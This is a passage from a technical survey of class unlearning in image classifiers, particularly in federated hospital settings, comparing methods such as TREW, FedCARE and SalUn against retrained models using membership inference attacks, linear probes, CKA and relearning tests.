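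Suppose the original model gives a car image the probabilities 0.90 for car, 0.06 for truck, 0.03 for plane and 0.01 for frog. TREW first drops the car probability and divides each of the others by their sum, 0.10. This gives 0.60 for truck, 0.30 for plane and 0.10 for frog, the same as masking the car label would.

Rescaling keeps the old proportions between truck, plane and frog, but retrained models favour similar classes more strongly, such as truck for a car image. A likely reason is that the original model had to learn to tell cars from trucks, while the retrained model never saw a car. Each time the original model trained on a car image, the update lowered the score of each wrong label in proportion to that label's probability, so the truck score fell the most.

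TREW corrects for this by multiplying each rescaled probability p̃ by a factor that grows with the class's similarity s to the removed class:

q(y | x) = p̃(y | x) × exp(β × s_y) / (sum of the same product over all remaining classes)

The number β sets the strength of the tilt. Let the similarities to car be 0.5 for truck, 0.2 for plane and 0 for frog, and let β be 2. The factors are then exp(1) = 2.72, exp(0.4) = 1.49 and exp(0) = 1. The products are 1.63, 0.45 and 0.10, and dividing by their sum of 2.18 gives the tilted probabilities:

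| Target for the car image | Truck | Plane | Frog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescaled | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Tilted | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.05 |
| Uniform | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues prove two propositions about this formula. The first concerns the answer's average similarity to the removed class, which is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.36 after rescaling and about 0.42 after tilting. They show that the tilted output is closer to the original model's output, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, than any other distribution with the same average. Tilting therefore changes the original answer as little as possible to reach a given preference for similar classes.

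The second proposition says when tilting brings the answer closer to the retrained model's. Suppose the retrained model would give the car image 0.85 for truck, 0.12 for plane and 0.03 for frog. Here is how far the target is from that answer for different values of β:

| β | Truck | Plane | Frog | Divergence from retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (rescaling only) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.150 |
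| 2 | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.031 |
| 3.8 | 0.84 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.003 |
| 10 | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.175 |

The best value is about 3.8, and a uniform output would have a divergence of 0.60. In general, if the best value βₜ is positive, every β between 0 and βₜ does better than rescaling. So does any β above it up to

βₜ + √(2Δ/v)

where Δ is the improvement at βₜ and v is an upper limit on the variance of the similarities. In the example, this guarantees an improvement up to a β of about 6.8. At 10, tilting does more harm than good.

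Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues infer from experiments with retrained models that βₜ is positive, since the proposition doesn't show this. A user also can't find the value of βₜ from the proposition, because calculating it requires the retrained model's answers.

TREW measures the similarity between classes by comparing the directions of their weights in the last layer of the original model. It then converts the results into scores that add up to one. The experiments comparing TREW with other methods set β to 10, which has a mild effect because the scores differ so little. For cars in CIFAR-10, it raises the truck's weight in the formula from 0.11, an equal share among nine classes, to 0.15.

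TREW then fine-tunes the original model for ten passes, using the true labels for the remaining classes and the tilted probabilities for the removed one. Accuracy on the removed class fell to 0%. On the remaining classes, it was 94.28% on CIFAR-10, compared with 94.83% for the retrained model, and 78.05% on CIFAR-100, compared with 78.30%. When the outputs for the removed class were attacked, TREW's results were also closer to the retrained model's than those of ten other methods. With β at 20, however, accuracy on the remaining classes of CIFAR-10 dropped to 77.67%.

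A version that calculated similarities separately for each image did worse. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues explain that retrained models treat images of the removed class much alike, so per-image similarities add detail that retraining doesn't produce. When several classes are removed at once, TREW spreads the probability over only the remaining classes. Accuracy on the remaining CIFAR-100 classes was 74.84% after ten classes were removed together, compared with 72.62% when they were removed one after another.

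### TREW in a federation

Parts of TREW would be easy to use in a federation. The similarities come from the shared model's last layer, so the server could calculate them once, without any client's data. North and East could then each calculate tilted probabilities for their own pneumonia X-rays. They would need a frozen copy of the original model, as in FedQUIT, so that these targets stay fixed while the shared model changes.

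Training is harder to adapt because TREW, like the incompetent teacher, needs examples of the removed class and all the others. West would have to join the same rounds as North and East, and the server would have to balance the clients' updates so that the removal doesn't damage West's class. Skewed training might also make the last layer a less reliable measure of similarity.

If North and East delete their pneumonia X-rays before the recovery rounds, nothing in the recovery data keeps the model's answers on pneumonia near the target, and they might drift away again as the rest of the model improves. The hospitals could instead run the tilted training until the end and delete the X-rays afterwards, if the reason for the removal allows it. If no client with pneumonia X-rays is still online, the method can't run at all.

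Romandini and colleagues describe a federated method, momentum degradation, that aims to match the retrained model's outputs. The clients train a fresh model together, and the shared model's weights move towards the fresh model's. The client that wants the removal then uses the fresh model's outputs on its own data as labels for the shared model. According to Guo and colleagues, the fresh model trains only on the remaining classes, so it is in effect a retrained model whose training stopped early.

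This approach avoids guessing at similarities, but it works only if the fresh model becomes good enough quickly. In the 2024 tests by Guo and colleagues, momentum degradation reached 82.60% accuracy on the remaining classes of skewed CIFAR-10, three points below retraining. On CIFAR-100, it reached only 8.95%. They attribute the low score to the fresh model, a larger network that needed more rounds to learn.

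### There are many retrained models

Training starts from random weights and uses the examples in random order. In a federation, the clients that take part in each round also vary at random. Romandini and colleagues point out that nobody can realistically reproduce past rounds exactly. For the same image of a car, five retrained models might put the probability of "truck" at 0.62, 0.71, 0.75, 0.78 and 0.84.

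The target is therefore a distribution over retrained models. An unlearned model that outputs 0.70 is consistent with these five, and one that outputs 0.33 is not. Matching their average differs slightly from matching the distribution, because the average can be an output that no retrained model would give. If half of the retrained models gave an image a probability near 100% of being a truck and the other half gave it a probability near 100% of being a plane, the average would be about 50% for each.

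The definition must be based on how likely training without the removed data is to produce a given model, not just on whether it could. Baumhauer and colleagues point out that a computer could produce any set of weights by guessing, so even the original model "could have been obtained" without the removed class.

They also measured how much the randomness matters. They trained 100 small networks on all of CIFAR-10 and others without the aeroplane class, then compared the scores the two groups gave to aeroplane images. They used the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, averaged over 1,000 random directions in the space of scores. It is 0 when the distributions are identical.

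| Comparison with retrained networks | CIFAR-10 | MNIST (handwritten digits) |
|---|---|---|
| Another 100 retrained networks | 0.015 | 0.017 |
| Original networks with the label cut off | 0.115 | 0.184 |
| Same, with the remaining scores shifted | 0.038 | 0.100 |

The last row shows their own method, which shifts the remaining scores for the removed class to a more typical level without changing which label comes first. On CIFAR-10, cutting off the label left a distance more than seven times as large as the one between two groups of retrained networks. Randomness widens the range of acceptable answers, but some answers still fall outside it.

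Those figures compare groups of 100 models, which averages out much of the variation, but a federation usually has only one unlearned model. Single retrained models can differ much more, especially with label skew. In one test on skewed CIFAR-10 data, Wei and colleagues report a retrained score of 12.15% with a spread of 8.80 points. Their own method was 11.84 points away, a gap that is difficult to judge without knowing the spread.

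### The retrained model is missing when it is needed

A hospital federation that could retrain its model without the class would not need an unlearning method. Chen and colleagues say their method can't assume access to the retrained model. Matching that model can still be the correct standard, but the hospitals can't directly check whether their own model meets it.

Subtracting the updates that involved pneumonia does not produce the retrained model. Chen and colleagues prove that the difference between the original and retrained models is a sum over all the training rounds, in which later rounds transform the effect of earlier ones. For example, if pneumonia shifts a weight by 0.10 in the first of two rounds, and the second round multiplies that shift by 1.5 and adds another 0.05, the total difference is 0.20. Subtracting only the 0.05 added in the second round leaves a difference of 0.15.

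Methods that estimate the retrained model's answers don't need retraining for each request, but they still need some. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues chose a β of 10 after tests that included a comparison with retrained models, and the same value then worked on other image collections. It is still unclear whether that value suits X-rays in a skewed federation, and finding out would require retraining at least once, perhaps on a smaller scale.

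The hospitals would also have to decide which retrained model they mean. Chen and colleagues keep the training procedure but recalculate who takes part and how much each client counts. If East has since left, the hospitals could mean the model that all three would have trained without pneumonia, or the one that North and West could train now. The first is closer to the meaning of "never seen", but the hospitals can no longer train it without East.

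### When the retrained model is confidently wrong

The retrained model's answer may be a bad one to give a doctor. If it labels a pneumonia X-ray as tuberculosis with 86% confidence, the standard requires the unlearned model to do the same. For federations whose clients hold different information about the same people, *Certifying the Right to Be Forgotten* (2025) argues instead that genuine unlearning should leave the model unable to distinguish between classes rather than make it misclassify. It therefore trains the model to give every class equal probability on the removed examples.

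Like the earlier arguments from harm, this is a reasonable wish for a model in use but not a good account of forgetting. The hospitals would have the same safety problem if they had retrained from scratch, or if a patient arrived with a disease that was never in the data. A check for unfamiliar X-rays would help in all these cases, and it doesn't depend on which class the federation removed. Without such a check, the hospitals may prefer a model that is unsure about pneumonia, but they would be choosing safer answers over a faithful removal.

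Matching outputs also reveal little about what the owner of the model has kept. Baumhauer and colleagues describe an owner who keeps the old model but answers every query with a new one trained without the removed data. Because this owner's outputs are exactly right, they conclude that a definition based on outputs alone works only when the owner acts in good faith.

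## What a model that never saw the class answers

Researchers have tested whether retrained models choose at random by training models without a class and then showing them examples of that class. Most of these tests used small photographs, and the models' answers were far from random.

### Automobiles become trucks

Wang, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and Sundaram (2025), in *On the Necessity of Output Distribution Reweighting for Effective Class Unlearning*, trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without the automobile class. The model tended to label automobile images as trucks. For a later version of the paper, which introduced TREW, a method that tilts the original model's probabilities towards similar classes, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues retrained models without each of the ten classes in turn. Each model assigned images of its missing class mainly to a few similar classes.

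They also compared the retrained model's probabilities with the original model's rescaled probabilities, which are what a mask would leave. The retrained model favoured truck much more strongly for automobiles, and favoured a few classes more strongly for frogs. The original model's rescaled probabilities therefore favour roughly the same classes as the retrained model's, but less strongly.

The masked model of Muizz and colleagues matched a retrained model's label on 62.4% of the removed class's images. The match would have been only about 11% if the retrained model had assigned each label at random from the nine remaining classes, so this result also suggests that its labels are not random.

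The evidence is less clear when there are many classes. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues removed beavers from CIFAR-100 and found that the retrained model's features for beavers mixed with those for shrews. But their plot shows only shrews and the first eight classes on the dataset's list, including beavers, so some beavers may have ended up near classes that aren't shown. When they removed willow trees, the unlearned model labelled 25% of them as palm trees, 17% as forest and 14% as oak trees, while an even spread over the other 99 classes would give each about 1%. A retrained model might label the willows differently.

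This pattern is also easy to find in CIFAR-10 because the dataset contains pairs of similar classes, such as automobiles and trucks or cats and dogs. None of these experiments removed a disease from an X-ray dataset, where the nearest remaining class may be much less obvious.

### Retrained models in a federation

The federated evidence comes from Guo and colleagues, whose observations led them to develop FUCRT. They trained federated CIFAR-10 models without automobiles and plotted the images' features with t-SNE, which draws long lists of numbers as points on a flat map and keeps similar lists close together.

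Automobiles form their own cluster in the original model, but in the retrained model they lie among the trucks and aeroplanes, mostly with the trucks. The remaining classes still form separate clusters. Guo and colleagues saw the automobiles merge with the trucks whether the clients' shares of each class were even or skewed. They report the same tendency on CIFAR-100, the clothing pictures and the satellite images. The published version of their paper also describes the removed data as clustering within related categories.

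In a further test, Guo and colleagues relabelled all the automobiles as one randomly chosen class and trained the federation on the new labels. The automobiles didn't look like the other images with that label, and the two groups stayed in separate clusters. When FUCRT used a similar class as the substitute, the two groups merged into one cluster.

These results are the best reason to expect the pattern in a federation, but they are t-SNE maps, which can exaggerate or hide gaps between groups. The maps also don't show what share of the automobiles the model labelled "truck".

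The skew was also milder than in Chen and Shu's medical federations, where even the retrained models often got the remaining classes wrong. Such models may be more erratic on examples of a class they have never seen.

### The class membership inference attack

If retrained models reliably take automobiles for trucks, then an unlearned model that does something else gives itself away. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues turned this into a test, the class membership inference attack, or CMIA. In the first version by Wang and colleagues, where it had a different name, it works like this for automobiles:

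1. Find the remaining class most similar to the removed one, here truck.
2. Run the test images of the remaining classes through the model and record the probability of "truck" for each.
3. Train a detector to separate the 1,000 truck images from the 8,000 others, using only that probability.
4. Run the 1,000 automobile images through the model and count how many the detector accepts as trucks.
5. Do the same with a retrained model and compare the two counts.

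The detector is a support vector machine, a standard tool for drawing a boundary between two groups. Its input is one number per image, so the boundary is usually a cut-off value.

The table shows the share of automobiles the detector accepted. The first version gives the share rejected, so its figures here are 100% minus that share. Fine-tuning means further training on the remaining classes only, and SalUn changes only the weights with the most influence on the removed class.

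| Model | First version | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 99.9% | 90.10% |
| TREW | not tested | 83.63% |
| Fine-tuning | 77.9% | 76.65% |
| Random labels | 19.3% | 35.18% |
| SalUn | 23.2% | 6.51% |

The retrained model is near the top in both versions, and random labels and SalUn are far below it. The exact figures are less dependable. SalUn did slightly better than random labels in the first version and much worse in the revision, so the order of these two methods, which both fail badly, isn't reliable evidence of which is better.

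The revision also averages the results over all ten CIFAR-10 classes. The detector accepted 95.27% of the removed class for retrained ResNet-18 models and 94.10% for VGG19, so the pattern doesn't depend on one kind of network. But the ResNet figure has a spread of 10.92 points, and since no score can exceed 100%, at least one class or training run must have scored below 85%.

### Acceptance is not the share of trucks

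It would be easy to read the 90.10% as "the retrained model called 90% of the automobiles trucks". The detector measures something else. Suppose its cut-off is a truck probability of 40%, and consider three automobile images:

| Image | Probability of truck | Highest other probability | Model's label | Detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 45% | 50% (ship) | Ship | Accepts |
| B | 35% | 20% (aeroplane) | Truck | Rejects |
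| C | 90% | 5% (ship) | Truck | Accepts |

The share accepted can therefore be higher or lower than the share labelled "truck", depending on the cut-off. Still, it's hard to see how a model that chose at random could score 90%. If it gave each image a confident random label, the detector would accept about 11%. If it gave every class a probability of exactly 1/9, the detector would reject every image at this cut-off, but accept every image at a cut-off below 11%. Equal probabilities could therefore produce a high score in principle, but the retrained model's strong preference for "truck" rules out that explanation here.

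Higher acceptance isn't always better either, although the tables in the revision mark it that way. The aim is to match the retrained model, and a method can overshoot. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues varied β, the strength of TREW's tilt, in a separate set of runs on automobiles:

| β | Accepted | Accuracy on remaining classes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (rescaling only) | 47.2% | 94.35% |
| 5 | 76.1% | 94.37% |
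| 10 | 82.1% | 94.28% |
| 15 | 87.8% | 93.78% |
| 20 | 98.6% | 77.67% |
| Retrained model | 90.1% | 94.58% |

By this test, 15 looks like a better choice than the 10 they chose, though it lowers accuracy by half a point. The top row also confirms that the proportions a mask leaves are not enough, at least when the whole network is trained to reproduce them.

The result also depends heavily on which layers are trained. In the first version of the paper, Wang and colleagues used rescaling without any tilt. When they trained every layer towards the rescaled outputs, the detector accepted 48.6% of the automobiles, close to the 47.2% in the table. When they trained only one middle block and the last layer, it accepted 96.9%. The choice of layers changed the acceptance rate almost as much as the whole range of tilts did, and they don't explain why.

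CMIA is harder to interpret when a federation removes several classes. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues used TREW to remove CIFAR-100 classes one after another. The average acceptance was 96.29% for one class, 92.31% for five and 87.07% for ten. They attribute the decline to errors that build up from one removal to the next. That may be right, but they don't report the retrained models' scores, which could also fall. For example, if a federation removes automobiles and later trucks, a model retrained without both classes can no longer mistake automobiles for trucks.

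### What the mismatch gives away

If a model responds to photographs of automobiles differently from a model that was never trained on any, the most likely explanation is that someone trained it on automobiles and then tried to remove them. An outsider who notices the difference can infer the removal, but not which photographs were in the training data.

Conventional membership tests tend to miss this because they usually look at the model's confidence in the true label, which a removal method drives close to zero for every image of the class. A test that checks only whether "automobile" has gone doesn't detect what has happened to "truck". On one conventional test, averaged over the CIFAR-10 classes, SalUn scored 96.33%, close to the retrained model's 100%, but on CMIA it scored 9.62% against the retrained model's 95.27%.

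The attack would have little practical use if it needed the federation's own training data, so Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues split the CIFAR-10 training images in two. They trained the original model on one part and a hypothetical attacker's single model, without automobiles, on the other. The attacker had the public test images and could see the attacked model's outputs, but had none of that model's training data. The detector accepted 83.1% of automobiles for the retrained model, 86.1% for TREW, 66.8% for fine-tuning, 26.1% for random labels and 2.11% for SalUn.

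Anyone with a comparable set of pictures could spot SalUn from those figures. Fine-tuning is harder to spot. Its score is 16 points below the retrained model's, but that model's score is seven points lower than in the main experiment, and an attacker with only one reference model can't tell how large a gap is normal.

Unlearning researchers worried about conspicuous forgetting long before CMIA. They often call it the Streisand effect, after Barbra Streisand, whose lawsuit over a photograph of her house made the photograph famous. A model that has never seen a class makes ordinary mistakes about it. They argue that if an unlearning method pushes the model's answers far from those mistakes, the class stands out from everything else the model doesn't know, and the attempt to erase it reveals what was removed.

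Even a model that labelled automobiles confidently and at random would have about 11% of them accepted as trucks. SalUn's figure is only 6.51%, so its model seems to avoid calling automobiles trucks, which is the most natural mistake.

How much this matters depends on the class. Every hospital in the federation already knows that pneumonia was removed, and an outsider who finds out that the model once covered it learns little. In face recognition, each class is a person, and someone with a few photographs of her might work out that she used to be in the system, which could be the fact she wanted erased. However, Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues didn't test faces, and they ran all their attacks on centrally trained models.

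Guo and colleagues attacked federated models with a conventional membership test on CIFAR-10. Pruning and momentum degradation came close to the retrained model when they removed one class but moved away from it when they removed three, while FUCRT stayed close. No one has shown how label skew affects CMIA, which depends on a reliable probability for one particular neighbour. If only one client has truck images, that probability may be much noisier.

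### A test that compares whole groups of models

CMIA looks at one neighbouring class. U-LiRA, a stronger attack by other researchers, asks whether an output is more typical of unlearned models or of retrained ones. The attacker makes examples of both kinds, known as shadow models, and records how each kind responds to the removed class. For a new output, the attacker compares two likelihoods:

ratio = (likelihood of this output from an unlearned model) / (likelihood of this output from a retrained model)

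If the ratio is above 1, the attacker guesses "unlearned". Suppose the unlearned shadow models usually give automobiles a truck probability near 20%, and the retrained ones usually give about 80%. An output of 75% then points to a retrained model. If the two groups respond the same way, the attacker can only guess and is right half the time, so 50% is the ideal score for an unlearning method.

Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues trained three ResNet-18 models on CIFAR-10 and applied each unlearning method to them, then trained three more without the class. They set the decision rule on some of these models and tested it on one left out. The table lists the results beside the average CMIA scores. SCRUB trains a student model to copy the original except on the removed data, and SCAR uses unrelated images instead of the remaining data to preserve accuracy.

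| Method | U-LiRA accuracy (ideal 50%) | CMIA acceptance (retrained 95.27%) |
|---|---|---|
| TREW | 71.12% | 95.82% |
| SCRUB | 71.91% | 10.24% |
| Fine-tuning | 72.57% | 84.78% |
| SCAR | 92.38% | 71.93% |
| Random labels | 96.79% | 49.21% |
| SalUn | 97.50% | 9.62% |

Random labels do very badly because an attacker can almost always tell that the model's answers didn't come from retraining. This is probably the most direct evidence against treating random answers as a sign that a model behaves like one that never saw the class.

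TREW does much better, but it isn't close to 50%, and its lead over SCRUB and fine-tuning is too small to mean much with three shadow models on each side. A lighter version of TREW, which changes only two layers, scored 67.72%. An attacker can also combine guesses from several images. If the guesses were independent and each 71% likely to be right, a majority vote over 25 images would be right about 99% of the time. Guesses about a single model aren't independent, so the true figure would be lower, but 71% per image is still weak secrecy.

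SCRUB is about as hard to detect as TREW on U-LiRA, but its CMIA score differs from the retrained model's by 85 points. SCAR shows the opposite pattern. A method can evidently match the retrained model on one statistic but not another, so passing only one of the tests isn't enough.

### What the random-choice view can reply

Someone who holds the random-choice view could accept all of this and say that the ideal was meant only for a class unlike any other. Automobiles resemble trucks, but a removed class might not clearly resemble any remaining class, and then there would be no reason to expect the model to favour one wrong label.

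This is a fair objection to the choice of datasets. Datasets of everyday objects contain classes that resemble one another, and the experiments don't include a class chosen because it resembles no other. But a model that never saw such a class wouldn't necessarily label its images at random. It has to assign each image to some class, and it may confidently choose one that shares a background colour or a texture. The choice might vary between training runs, which would be random in a sense, but each trained model could still give the whole class the same label.

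The automobile results also show that near-equal similarities between classes in the original model are a poor guide to how a model that never saw the class would answer. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues measured similarity by the original model's last-layer weights, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. Automobile scored 0.937 with truck, 0.922 with ship and 0.919 with aeroplane, yet the retrained model strongly favoured truck when classifying automobiles, rather than dividing them fairly evenly among the three.

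The methods tested don't choose truly at random. Training on random labels only crudely approximates random choice, and the detector's 35.18% suggests that the result still leaned towards truck. A model that did choose truly at random might behave differently, but it would be further from the retrained model on this measure, so it would probably be easier to detect.

The better reply is to drop the claim that random answers resemble retraining and rely only on the arguments from harm. Measurements of retrained models cannot refute those arguments, because they concern how the deployed system should behave. The evidence shows only that uncertain answers probably let outsiders tell what the federation removed, which does not harm hospitals that have publicly announced the removal.

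A federation that wants to hide the removal could give the same uncertain answer to every unfamiliar X-ray, so that pneumonia no longer stands out. This works only if pneumonia X-rays are just as unfamiliar to the underlying model as they would be to a retrained one.

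## The view that the class must also be gone from the internal features

Suppose the hospitals' unlearned model classifies every X-ray exactly as a retrained model would. On the strictest view of success, the removal may still have failed, because the layers before the output could separate pneumonia X-rays from all the others. Someone with a copy of the weights could then restore a working pneumonia detector by attaching a new output layer or by training the model briefly on a few pneumonia X-rays.

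The absolute form of this view requires that the features reveal nothing about the removed class. The relative form requires only that they reveal no more than a retrained model's features do. Even retrained models fail the absolute form, so a federation's choice between the two matters a good deal.

### What the last layer ignores

A ResNet-18 turns each image into 512 features in its penultimate layer. With ten labels, the last layer can respond to at most ten independent directions among the 512, so the features can vary in at least 502 other directions without changing any label's score.

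*Erased, but Not Gone* proves that identical outputs don't guarantee identical features. Suppose a model has three features. The tuberculosis score equals the first, the fracture score equals the second, and the third has no effect. A retrained model gives a pneumonia X-ray the features (2, 1, 0). An unlearned model gives it (2, 1, 5), but sets the third feature to 0 for every other X-ray. Both models output the same probabilities, yet the unlearned model's third feature identifies every pneumonia X-ray.

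The proof shows only that this can happen. A mask is the extreme case in practice because it leaves the model's features unchanged.

### Linear probes

A linear probe measures how much information about the removed class remains in the features. The tester freezes the network, replaces its last layer, and trains the new one on the features of labelled images, including images of the removed class. If the new layer recognises that class, the features still separate it from the others.

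*Erased, but Not Gone* reports such a test on CIFAR-10 models from which the researchers had removed the aeroplane class. The retrained model and all the unlearned models in this table labelled almost no aeroplanes correctly with their own last layers, but the probes did much better. POUR is the method that subtracts the removed class's direction from the features, and Amnesiac is another unlearning method.

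| Model | Probe accuracy, aeroplanes | Probe accuracy, other classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.20% | 98.11% |
| Retrained | 45.14% | 98.26% |
| SCRUB | 46.02% | 98.08% |
| SSD | 70.24% | 97.37% |
| POUR, with further training | 70.24% | 96.50% |
| Amnesiac | 74.68% | 97.45% |
| POUR, subtraction only | 83.38% | 98.10% |

A probe recognised 45% of aeroplanes from features learned without any labelled CIFAR-10 aeroplanes, whereas guessing would score 10%. Only the excess over 45%, which is 25 points for SSD, suggests that something remains from the removed class. All these networks, including the retrained one, started from weights trained on CIFAR-100, and a model retrained from random weights might have scored differently.

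The idealised geometry behind POUR helps explain its high score. In that geometry, the subtraction moves aeroplanes to the centre of the feature space, with the nine other classes arranged around them. The model's outputs for aeroplanes become uniform, but a ten-label probe can easily assign the centre its own label. A probe with only two labels, "aeroplane" and "other", would fail because it draws a single flat boundary, which can't separate the centre from the classes surrounding it.

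Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) used two-label probes in *Do Vision Models Truly Forget?*, which studies vertical federated learning. In this setting, each party holds a different part of every example, such as half of each image, and one party holds the labels. The parties routinely send features to one another, so the features are more exposed than in an ordinary federation. The table shows three of the paper's datasets. UNSIR and Boundary Unlearning, which shifts the model's decision boundaries, both reduced accuracy on the removed class to 0% on all three.

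| Model | COVID-19 X-rays: probe | Remaining classes | Brain scans: probe | Remaining classes | CIFAR-10: probe | Remaining classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 79.2% | 92.8% | 79.8% | 99.1% | 82.8% | 89.7% |
| Boundary Unlearning | 94.7% | 77.9% | 88.1% | 72.4% | 86.8% | 47.4% |
| UNSIR | 77.2% | 70.9% | 74.2% | 51.4% | 69.5% | 23.3% |

Random guessing scores about 50% here, and the retrained model again scores far above that. Boundary Unlearning exceeds the retrained model by 15 points on the COVID-19 X-rays, which is strong evidence of leftover class information. The CIFAR-10 result is much weaker. The gap there was 4.8 points, and it shrank to 0.4 when Yu and colleagues replaced the linear probe with a small neural network. On the X-rays, the gap was still nearly 12 points after the same change.

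They also probed earlier layers. After the first block of layers, the probe found no more in the CIFAR-10 features from Boundary Unlearning (67.1%) than in those from the retrained model (67.6%). The gap appeared in later layers, where features become more specific to particular classes.

The evidence is thinner for ordinary federations. Chen and Shu drew t-SNE maps of penultimate-layer features after removing one cell type from their blood-cell federation, and they report that a method can match the retrained model's accuracy and still leave the removed cells clustered together. They didn't measure the clustering with a probe. A cluster alone proves little, because on the COVID-19 X-rays of Yu and colleagues, even the retrained model's features formed a clear cluster for the class it had never seen. In the federated models of Guo and colleagues, however, the unseen automobiles lay mostly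 among the trucks.

For some labels, the examples don't form a cluster in the internal features even before removal. Chen and Shu found this in the models that answer questions about medical images, where the right answer depends on the question as well as the image. Because of this, the examples of the removed answer were already scattered among the rest, and a feature-level removal had little to break up.

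### Comparing two models' features as a whole

Researchers also compare two models with centred kernel alignment (CKA). They run the same images through both and, for each model, tabulate how similar its features are for every pair of images. CKA measures how well the two tables agree, from 0 to 1. The order in which each model stores the information doesn't affect the score.

*Are We Truly Forgetting?* (2025) reports that unlearned models' features resembled the original model's more than a retrained model's. This is not conclusive evidence that the class remains, because an unlearned model starts from the original's weights, a retrained model starts afresh, and even two retrained models differ by chance. *Erased, but Not Gone* accounts for chance by using ten retrained models. On aeroplane images, pairs of these models had a CKA of about 0.78 to 0.84. A model unlearned with SSD had a CKA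 of only 0.60 with them, so its features differ from theirs by more than chance.

A model's features can differ from a retrained model's without retaining knowledge of the class, though. SCRUB's CKA with the retrained models was 0.52, lower than the original model's 0.58, yet the linear probe recovered hardly more aeroplane information from SCRUB's features than from the retrained model's. SCRUB seems to have changed the features in some other way.

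Distance from the original model is an even poorer guide. *Erase at the Core* (2026) proposes a method for erasing classes from a model's features and treats a lower CKA with the original as better. But when ten CIFAR-100 classes were removed, the retrained model's CKA with the original was 0.73 on images of those classes. A method that scores far below this has changed the features more than retraining would. On the COVID-19 X-rays, Boundary Unlearning had a lower CKA with the original (0.957) than the retrained model did (0.981), even though its features revealed much more about the removed class.

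### The relearning test

In a relearning test, the tester trains the unlearned model on examples of the removed class and measures how soon it recognises the class again. Chen and Shu report that three passes over the data restored the class in their blood-cell federation, and that the same thing happened with the retrained model.

They conclude that class removal is fragile because it resets the output layer but leaves the features beneath it intact. That may be true of some unlearning methods, but it can't explain how the retrained model could recover the class. That model was trained from scratch without the removed cells, so its output layer had not been reset and none of its features came from those cells. It could recover because the features it had learned from the other blood cells were good enough, and because it learned the class from the relearning images.

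The design of the test may also have made recovery easy. Chen and Shu define the test as training on the removed data and then measuring accuracy on that data. If the training includes no other classes, a model can score 100% by giving every image the removed label. Almost any classifier could learn to do that quickly, regardless of its earlier training.

Fast relearning is therefore evidence of retained knowledge only if the model relearns faster than the retrained model does with the same images and settings. Chen and Shu say in one place that after a durable erasure, accuracy following relearning stays near the retrained model's, and in another that it stays low. Since the retrained model recovers, the second definition would count retraining as a failure. Testing only after three passes can also hide a difference, because a model that recovered in one pass would look the same as one that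 needed all three.

*Erased, but Not Gone* makes a better comparison by training each model on five aeroplane images and counting the passes until the model recognises at least 90% of the test aeroplanes.

| Model | Runs that recovered | Passes needed | Accuracy on other classes at that point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 7 of 10 | 44–48 | 36–58% |
| SSD | 3 of 3 | 25–35 | 79–83% |
| POUR, with further training | 2 of 3 | 15–16 | 77–78% |
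| SCRUB | 3 of 3 | 4–5 | 0% |
| Amnesiac | 0 of 3 | Not reached | – |

SSD and POUR recovered the class sooner than any retrained model and kept more of their accuracy on the other classes. This is good evidence that they had retained something of the class, although it rests on only three runs each. SCRUB recovered fastest, but its 0% accuracy on the other classes suggests that it just learned to label everything as an aeroplane.

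The Amnesiac model never relearned the class, even though a probe on its internal features could recognise three quarters of the aeroplanes. Probes and relearning tests evidently measure different things, and a federation that relied on only one could be wrong about whether the class is gone.

Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri (2026), in *Source-Free Class Relearning*, point out that any test with labelled examples may build the class anew instead of uncovering it. Their own test uses no images at all:

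1. Generate random lists of numbers in place of features, and run them through the unlearned model's last layer.
2. For each remaining class, keep the lists that the layer assigns to it most confidently, with that label.
3. Take the lists that it assigns least confidently, and label them as the removed class.
4. Train only the last layer on these labelled lists, then test the model on real images.

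The test relies on the model tending to give low-confidence answers for images of a removed class. A layer trained to put its new label on low-confidence cases will then catch some of those images. Dehghani and colleagues prove that a training step on the relabelled lists moves the model towards recognising the class if, on average, the lists point in a similar enough direction to the real features.

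They tried this on three image collections and three kinds of network, and subtracted a retrained model's score from each result. Several unlearning methods allowed substantial recovery of the class, but only some allowed more than the retrained model did. Here too, a model that never saw the class can show the same effect, so recovering a class without any pictures of it doesn't prove that the model remembered it.

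### FedCARE's recovery step

FedCARE is the federated method that most directly tries to prevent relearning. Li and colleagues use the term for the model's drift back towards its old state during the recovery rounds, while the clients train on the remaining data. Their use of it doesn't cover someone deliberately training the model on the removed class.

FedCARE has the clients freeze the feature extractor, and the server filters their updates to the last layer. Suppose two weights in that layer were (3, 1) in the original model and (1, 1) after the erasing step. Raising the first weight would move the layer back toward the original, so if the clients' averaged update is (0.5, 0.2), the server drops the first part and applies (0, 0.2). It does this even if the first weight was also helping the model recognise fractures.

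When Li and colleagues removed a client that had planted a trigger, they stopped the trigger completely only by using both safeguards, freezing and filtering. The trigger still worked 20.71% of the time with freezing alone and 29.60% with filtering alone (their text gives 36.60%). For class removal, they measured accuracy on the removed and remaining classes, but they didn't probe the features or train the model on the removed class again.

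A method that can remove a planted trigger can't be assumed to remove a class. In Chen and Shu's relearning tests, the removed class came back but planted triggers did not. The remaining data can help a model relearn a type of blood cell, because blood cells have much in common, but it would not help with a trigger, which is an arbitrary pattern.

Freezing the extractor stops the recovery rounds from rebuilding pneumonia features, but it also preserves any that survived the erasing step. The safeguards apply only to clients that follow the procedure. Anyone with a copy of the weights can unfreeze the whole network and train it on pneumonia X-rays.

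### How much erasure to demand

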